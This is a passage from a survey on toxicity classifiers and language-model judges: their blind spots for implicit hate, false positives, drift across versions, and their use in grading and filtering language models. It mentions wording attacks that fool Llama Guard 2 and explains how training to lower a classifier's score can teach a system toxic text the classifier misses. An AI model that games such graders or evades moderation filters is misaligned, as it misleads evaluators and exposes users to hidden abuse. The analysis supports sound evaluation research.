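GPT-5-chat, which the researchers accessed on 12 September 2025, averaged 0.40 on the six types when it was given examples. Every text in that task is labelled hateful, so a model that confuses a stereotype with a claim of inferiority is marked wrong even though it has recognised the hate. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model missed most of the hate. Random guessing among six equally common classes gives about 0.17, compared with 0.50 for two classes. The labels are also unreliable, since even the trained research assistants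 who assigned them often disagreed.

The three-way task in the middle column is closer to real moderation. GPT-5-chat scored 0.51 without examples, well above the 0.33 expected from guessing, but the older GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 both scored higher, and ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier, scored 0.61. ModernBERT had the advantage of training on thousands of labels from the same crowd workers who labelled the test, so some of its lead may reflect their labelling habits rather than better detection of implicit hate.

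The prompt's effect on scores is a more serious worry. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-5-chat's score by 0.09 on the three-way task and lowered it by 0.18 on the six types. Its score on the six types ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 across the three runs, which were meant to differ only in the examples the researchers had drawn. GPT-4o-mini fell to the level of guessing or below on all three tasks. A moderation team that ran a single test with one prompt could therefore badly misjudge these models.

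Nghiem and colleagues' own method trains a smaller model on a few labelled posts. The model writes an explanation for the correct label and others for the wrong labels, then learns to prefer the explanation for the correct one. With 256 posts per class, Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.64 on HateXplain, 0.69 on the three-way task and 0.60 on the six types. The paper describes these posts as 6% to 57% of the training data, but those percentages leave out an earlier round of training on a large general collection of toxic posts with explanations.

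An automated check found that at least 96% of the trained models' explanations supported the label the model had chosen. But the method only works because the models will write a plausible explanation for a wrong label, so a sensible explanation gives a moderator little evidence that the label is right.

### Which failures remain

Implicit hate remains difficult to detect for both retrained classifiers and language-model judges, including the classifier Vidgen and colleagues retrained and the moderation models Zeng and colleagues tested on metaphor.

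Small changes in wording can also still fool a language-model judge. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's attack succeeded on 80.5% of its attempts against Llama Guard 2. Switching off one attention head recovered 37.3 points of accuracy, but they haven't measured how this affects performance on ordinary text. They also gave Llama Guard 2 the ToxiGen statements they had altered to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Of the toxic statements, which are the ones someone evading moderation would care about, 31% to 42% fooled it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the effect as negligible because the figure for all the altered statements was only 8% to 15%.

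False positives on reclaimed slurs persist too, as WildGuard's results in *Policy Over Purpose* showed. A classifier built on a language model doesn't necessarily distinguish a slur used among friends from one used as an attack.

The evidence on negation and altered spelling is more mixed. A fixed classifier retrained on matched pairs did well on HateCheck, which includes both. Neither Nghiem and colleagues nor Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested policy-reading models on these failures separately. General language models were trained on many misspellings and negated sentences, so they may well do better than the 2017 version of Perspective.

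### Context, cost and changing versions

The strongest argument for language models is that a policy-reading model can also take in the earlier messages, the relationship between the speakers and the rules of the forum, which Perspective did not use. Dinan and colleagues' conversation task suggests that this context would help, since even a 2019 model improved by 0.074 in F1 when it was given what the reply was answering. But a simpler classifier that averaged the words together fell from 0.371 to 0.236 when the conversation was included.

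Language-model judges are more expensive to run than small classifiers because they need more computation. Llama Guard 2 has 64 times as many parameters as the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa, and it has to process the policy as well as the text. Including sixteen examples for each of six classes adds another 96 posts to every prompt. Perspective was free and answered in about a tenth of a second. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and at that volume a replacement that cost a hundredth of a cent per request would cost $50,000 a day. The expense would be minor for a small site, and a large one might use a cheap classifier for most comments and send only the doubtful ones to a language model. But comments that hide their hostility well get low scores from the classifier, so it would not send them to the language model and they would still be missed.

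Commercial models also change. Nghiem and colleagues used a version of GPT-5-chat whose name ends in "latest", so the access date matters. OpenAI's moderation service has a similar name, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind it may change. They advise new projects to use models with published weights and clear version numbers, and to publish the settings and full prompt of any language-model judge. A publisher who follows this advice can at least repeat a test after changing the policy and see what effect the change had.

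### When the judge is also being graded

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade the toxicity of other language models, but the judge may miss the same kinds of toxicity as the model it grades. GPT-3.5, for example, failed to detect many of its own implicitly toxic replies. If a developer uses such a judge to choose between two chatbots, the one whose toxicity the judge misses will look safer.

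This arrangement can easily come about. In the small study *TriEval* (2026), Srikantha, Singh and colleagues used Claude Haiku to judge four models, including Claude Haiku itself, for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. Yet they argue that letting a model under evaluation act as judge would be like asking students to mark their own exams. They wanted an inexpensive test and rejected Perspective partly because an outside service can change its method or go offline, but Claude Haiku is also an outside service.

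Haiku had the best toxicity score, averaging 0.050, while the others scored between 0.060 and 0.085. Self-grading probably didn't cause this, because a program searched each reply for phrases typical of refusals before the judge saw it, and automatically gave any match a score of 0.05. Haiku's average is exactly that number, so the judge may never have scored its replies. The researchers report that all four models refused all 30 prompts, so the ranking measures how the models worded their refusals.

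The experiments cost less than $2 in total, so many people will build something similar. The phrase list includes the single word "harmful". A reply that called immigrants harmful to the country would match it, receive a score of 0.05 and count as a refusal.

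## What goes wrong when the score stands for harm

Developers who grade a language model with a toxicity classifier usually report the share of its output that the classifier flags. To see how that share relates to the real one, let t be the share of texts that people would judge toxic, R the classifier's recall (the share of toxic texts it flags) and F its false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts it flags). The measured share m is then

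m = R × t + F × (1 − t).

In a hypothetical example, Model A writes something toxic 10% of the time, always as open abuse, and the classifier catches 90% of it. Model B writes something toxic 20% of the time, always implicitly, and the classifier catches 5% of it. The classifier also flags 2% of the harmless texts from each model.

| | True share | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Measured share |
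|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.90 × 10% = 9.0% | 0.02 × 90% = 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Model B | 20% | 0.05 × 20% = 1.0% | 0.02 × 80% = 1.6% | 2.6% |

Model B is twice as toxic as model A, but its measured toxicity is only about a quarter of model A's, and most of its flagged texts are harmless. A recall of 5% is plausible, since Perspective caught only about 3% of the implicitly toxic replies that Wen and colleagues obtained from GPT-3.5.

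Anyone who knows R and F can turn the formula round:

t = (m − F) / (R − F).

This gives the right answer for model A. But developers usually measure a classifier's recall on a test set of mostly explicit abuse. Using a recall of 0.9 for model B gives an estimate of 0.7% instead of 20%. Even with the correct recall, R − F is only 0.03, so an error of one percentage point in m changes t by 33 percentage points.

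### Ordinary text, evasive writers and trained systems

R and F should stay fairly steady if people write without thinking about the classifier and the language and subjects don't change much. A newspaper whose measured share doubles in a month then has reason to think abuse has risen, even if the share itself is wrong. Comparisons between different kinds of text are riskier. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and another in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In a third study they cite, on political incivility in tweets from the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

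People who want to get abuse past a filter change how they write, which lowers the classifier's recall, R. If 10% of a forum's comments were abusive, the same share as for model A, and the false positive rate stayed at 2%, a drop in recall from 0.9 to 0.3 would cut the measured share from 10.8% to 4.8%, even though the forum had just as much abuse as before.

A system trained to get low toxicity scores can learn to evade the classifier even if nobody intends it to. It can lower its score by writing less toxic text, by writing toxic text that the classifier doesn't recognise, or by avoiding harmless text that the classifier tends to flag. Developers want only the first, but training rewards all three. Experiments on language models have produced all three.

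### How Perspective came to grade language models

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test that made Perspective a standard grader. They scored sentences from a large collection of web pages, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became about 99,000 prompts, of which 21,744 scored above 0.5 and counted as toxic. A language model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores the continuations without the prompts. A continuation that is cruel only because of what it follows can therefore get a low score.

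The benchmark reports two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 and the much larger GPT-3 had 0.50. On toxic prompts, GPT-2 had 0.88 and GPT-3 had 0.87.

Taking 25 continuations reveals rare failures, but it also multiplies false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless continuations and its errors are independent, a model that never writes anything toxic will have a toxicity probability of

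1 − 0.98²⁵ = 0.40.

In practice, errors probably cluster on particular prompts, which would lower this figure. Still, unless the classifier makes almost no false positives, 0.48 can't mean that nearly half of innocent prompts lead GPT-2 to write something people would object to.

Three of the researchers compared Perspective's toxicity ratings with their own on 100 web documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents, where the correlation with its scores was 0.83, but on only 80% of the GPT-2 texts, where it was 0.65. They warned that the scores are biased towards particular words, miss subtler bias and flag harmless text.

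Other developers adopted the test anyway. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman calls it the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models and says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used Perspective for their models. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, reports that even mild prompts are very likely to produce some continuation that would be "judged as toxic by most people reviewing it". It bases this on Perspective's predicted probability, not on reviews by people.

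### When people rated the detoxified text

A year after the benchmark appeared, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, showed how far developers could lower the scores. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then tried three remedies. The first was to train the model only on documents with low Perspective scores, and the strictest version of this filter kept 22% of them. Another was to filter the output, generating up to four continuations and stopping at the first that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01. They also tried steering, which adjusts the model's internal state as it writes to lower the toxicity predicted by a small added classifier. The table gives the toxicity probability:

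| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three remedies | 0.01 | 0.08 |

They then had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations from every model. They included extra continuations with high scores and weighted the results to compensate. On average, the remedies reduced the toxicity that raters saw, and models with lower average scores mostly had lower human ratings too. The score was therefore a useful guide to the early improvements.

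Perspective's score was much less useful for individual texts from the detoxified models. After the strongest detoxification methods were applied, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This can happen even if the classifier itself doesn't change. The share of flagged texts that really are toxic is

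R × t / (R × t + F × (1 − t)).

With model A's recall and false-positive rate, 83% of flagged texts are toxic when 10% of all texts are, but only 31% when 1% are. If the model stops writing toxic text altogether, the classifier still flags 2% of its output. The developer can then lower the score only by making the model write fewer of the harmless texts that the classifier flags. For similar reasons, Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the scores further would make the models less toxic to people.

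### What detoxification takes away

The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this by loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The filtered model's loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filter discarded 78% of the documents, which may partly explain the decline.

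Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

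Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with dialect. African-American English made up only 0.07% of the original training documents. The model was already worse at predicting it, and filtering widened the gap.

The model's text also scored as more toxic when the prompts were in African-American English. After the strictest filter, the automatic toxicity probability was 0.22 for prompts in that dialect and 0.14 for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. But human raters gave the continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. They rated 100 texts per group, which may be too few to detect a small gap, but their ratings don't support the larger gap in the automatic scores.

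Loss can also hide damage. Suppose an output filter lets a text x through with probability a(x), which is never less than some minimum ε. If the language model gives x the probability p(x), the filtered model gives it a(x)p(x)/Z, where Z is the share of all output that passes. Since Z can't exceed 1, the filtered probability is at least ε × p(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss therefore rises by at most

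ln(1/ε) / n.

A filter that blocked 99 of every 100 texts about women would raise the loss on a 200-token article about a woman by no more than 0.023. A developer who checked only the loss would see almost no change, even though users would rarely get any text about women. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

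In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 in four ways, using comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, and tested it on harmless tweets. Some tweets were in African-American English, others expressed the same content in White-aligned English, and a further set mentioned minority identities.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets mentioning minorities. With another method, GeDi, they gradually increased the strength of detoxification. Perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English at first, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

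The 400 comes from a setting too extreme for a product. The crowd workers' ratings are closer to what a user would notice. All the detoxified models wrote less toxic text than plain GPT-2, but their continuations were consistently worse in topic, fluency and style for prompts in African-American English than for the other prompts, and tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless enough to include. Because classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, they may have left out some harmless tweets in that dialect, and the models might have done even worse on those. They also cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

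### Grading implicit hate with the wrong instrument

Some developers switched to classifiers meant for implicit hate. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, used a HateBERT classifier trained on ToxiGen to check the English part of the models' training text. The classifier gave about 0.2% of documents a score of 0.5 or higher.

In the formula, harmless documents contribute F × (1 − t) to the share of documents flagged, so the false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.2% unless most of the documents were toxic. But the flagged share is weak evidence of how much the classifier missed. Assuming it flagged no harmless documents, 0.4% of the documents were toxic if it caught half of the toxic ones, and 4% were if it caught one in 20. Its recall on whole web pages is hard to guess because it was trained on single statements, and about 42% of the "toxic" labels on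 those statements were probably wrong.

Meta chose not to filter the training text aggressively. *Llama 2* argues that unfiltered models may be easier to adapt to tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that filtering can accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data. Welbl and colleagues offer some support for the first argument. A toxicity classifier built on their strictly filtered model had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model.

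Llama 2 did no better than other models on toxicity, and the Llama 2 paper suggests the lack of data filtering as a possible reason. For the finished models, the ToxiGen metric classed 21.25% of outputs from the smallest Llama 2 model as toxic, compared with 23.00% for its predecessor. A small change in how recognisable the toxic outputs were could produce a difference of less than two percentage points.

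Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used Perspective to grade implicit hate. They repeated tests of DExperts, a method that steers a language model with two other models, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. The probability of each next token is

P ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti)^α,

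where α sets the strength of the steering, here 1.5. If the expert gives a swearword a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08, the ratio is 1/4 and the method divides the word's weight by 8. If both give a word the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the method leaves it alone. Most words in a politely phrased stereotype are probably close to that case.

On Gehman and colleagues' prompts, 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations scored 0.5 or more without steering, and none did with steering. The 4.2% figure is far below 48% partly because the researchers took only one continuation per prompt. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5% of the steered continuations scored 0.5 or more, which Surana and colleagues interpret as implicit hate getting past the steering.

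Confirming that interpretation would require human labels, but Perspective was the only grader. It had missed 72% of ToxiGen's toxic statements in the tests by Wen and colleagues. If it missed the same share here and flagged nothing harmless, the true figure would be about 5.4% instead of 1.5%. But it could easily miss a different share of GPT-2's continuations, and the 1.5% could also consist of open insults or false positives. The ToxiGen continuations were also longer, up to 30 tokens instead of 20, so they had more room for an offensive word. The experiment shows that steering was less successful at lowering Perspective's scores on these prompts, but it can't show how much implicit hate remained.

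### New scores for the same text

Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it, so the same text could get a new score. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored prompts that Gehman and colleagues had scored more than two years earlier. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports this as a 49% decrease, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

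Some of these changes corrected obvious errors. A sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Many of the largest increases were for text with swearwords inside longer words. The newer version may well have been better, but its scores weren't comparable with the old ones.

Perspective's scores for the same text can change over time, which matters when a researcher compares a new method with published results. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it. When the same text was scored again a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method then and compared it with UDDIA's published figure could have reported an improvement of nearly ten points even if the new method was no better.

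Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public Stanford benchmark that had added models at different times. The main toxicity figure, the share of outputs that Perspective classifies as toxic, changed for 13 models, which changed 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when its figure fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

The ranking was sensitive to rescoring because the models were so close together. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were at 8.3% and 10.1%. The least toxic models hardly moved. So HELM could still separate the best models from the worst, but a difference of one or two points in the middle of the table could come from the date of scoring.

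HELM also counted identical outputs only once. A model that wrote the same toxic sentence in all five attempts had a toxic share of one fifth for that prompt, while a model that wrote five different toxic sentences had a share of one. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same model different toxicity scores even when both use Perspective.

### One tool that labels, filters and grades

Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' survey, 18 are critiques of Perspective. The others divide as follows:

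| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To grade or attack language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in social science | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |

The researchers describe a loop in which developers use Perspective's scores as training labels, test the resulting models against Perspective or benchmarks it has labelled, and then use Perspective again to grade systems built from those models. A system that copies Perspective's errors then gets a better grade than one that corrects them.

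A small calculation shows what happens when the same classifier filters and grades. Suppose 1,000 documents include 80 that are explicitly toxic and 20 that are implicitly toxic, and the classifier has the recall and false-positive rates from the first example:

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly toxic | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Implicitly toxic | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Harmless | 900 | 18 | 882 |
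| All documents | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

The measured share falls from 9.1% to zero because the filter has removed everything the classifier flags. But 27 of the remaining 909 documents (3.0%) are toxic, and most of that toxicity is now implicit. The filter has made the collection much less toxic, but the classifier can no longer help find the toxic documents that remain. It also can't show that the filter removed the 18 harmless documents, which probably include a disproportionate number about minorities.

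A language model trained on the remaining documents writes new text, so its measured toxicity won't be exactly zero. But it will have learned mostly from text that already gets low toxicity scores from the classifier used to grade it.

No one knows how much this loop has distorted published results. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. One of their examples is less clear than they suggest. They list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's scores, but Surana and colleagues say that its two steering models learned from a Jigsaw collection, whose labels come from human raters. DExperts and Perspective are therefore related and reflect similar definitions of toxicity, but that doesn't show that DExperts was trained on Perspective's scores.

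### What the score is good for

Perspective became the standard partly because the alternatives were poor. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tonneau and colleagues that found Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models under realistic conditions, though it still performed badly in absolute terms. They also note that Jigsaw published data, documentation and its own tests for bias, so outsiders know more about Perspective's faults than about those of closed competitors. Its long list of known errors therefore doesn't mean it is worse than they are.

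The score can also show large differences in explicit abuse. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave seven models toxic prompts and reported a toxicity probability of 98.75% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 62.79% for the version trained to follow instructions. That training may also have made the model's hostility harder to detect, but a 36-point gap on openly offensive prompts probably reflects a real drop in open abuse.

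Their study also shows how easily people read too much into the scores. They describe toxicity probability as an average score and expected maximum toxicity as the highest possible score, yet for one model they report 99.50% for the average and 0.86 for the maximum. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so at least one description must be wrong. They also chose a threshold of 0.8 to ensure that the output was "inevitably toxic", which no threshold can guarantee. The outputs that scored 0.7 or more include a complaint that a psychiatrist "cannot even answer correctly, wtf?"

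Human review reduces the harm from such errors. Vasserman told Tech Brew that news sites and forums use Perspective to help moderators flag comments for review. A moderator can correct a false positive in a few seconds, if they are willing to overrule the score. But when a developer filters millions of documents or grades thousands of outputs automatically, nobody sees the error. Vasserman warned that developers can easily remove too much training data and leave a model unable to talk about some identities.

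### Using a learned score as a training target

The same reasoning applies to any learned score that stands in for human judgement. A low score during training shows that the system has found text the scorer rates well. People may not agree with that rating, and their agreement can change as training continues. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, the early reductions in the score came with real improvements, but the later ones may not have. When Wen and colleagues trained a model only to lower one classifier's toxicity score, people found its replies much less toxic, but classifiers missed a larger share of the toxicity that remained.

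Xu and colleagues expect similar side effects from steering language models by sentiment. Datasets that label text as positive or negative are often biased against some racial groups, so a model that learns to sound positive may also learn to avoid mentioning them. They didn't test this, and experiments on toxicity can't show how large the effect would be for other learned scores. Using a language model as the scorer doesn't remove the problem, since the scorer can miss the same kinds of toxicity as the model it grades.

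### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to have people label a sample that includes low-scoring texts. Welbl and colleagues included extra texts with high scores, which works well for finding false positives but poorly for finding misses. In the example with two models, people who read 100 unflagged texts from each would find about one toxic text from model A and about 19 from model B, enough to reverse the ranking.

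Human labels also have limits. Agreement among Welbl and colleagues' annotators was only 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha), and some opted out of reading toxic text. A developer can't ask people to read everything, so the sample they read has to be small and well chosen.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the grader should be independent of what it evaluates. Welbl and colleagues partly achieved this by filtering output with BERT and grading it with Perspective. But they had trained BERT on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, so the two classifiers probably shared some errors. To be independent, a grader needs different training labels as well as different software. Detoxify, the most common open alternative to Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw's data.

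Fixed classifier versions would make results repeatable. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing each model's output with its scores and the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a control set of texts each time. If the control scores have changed, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore every model. A fixed classifier gradually falls behind as slurs and coded language change, so its owner must still update it. Keeping the old version available would let researchers run both and see how much of a change in scores comes from the update.

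Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after it closes. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but recommend using them only for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they advise human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with published weights alongside them.

Welbl and colleagues also call for separate test sets for different kinds of toxicity. If a developer reports one combined figure, a fall in explicit toxicity can hide a rise in implicit toxicity. Suppose explicit toxicity falls from 8% to 2% of a model's output while implicit toxicity rises from 2% to 10%. At the rates used above, the share of output the classifier flags would fall from 9.1% to about 4.1%, although the share that is actually toxic would rise from 10% to 12%. Reporting the two kinds separately would reveal the rise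 only if people had labelled the implicit cases, because the classifier would flag just one in 20 of them.
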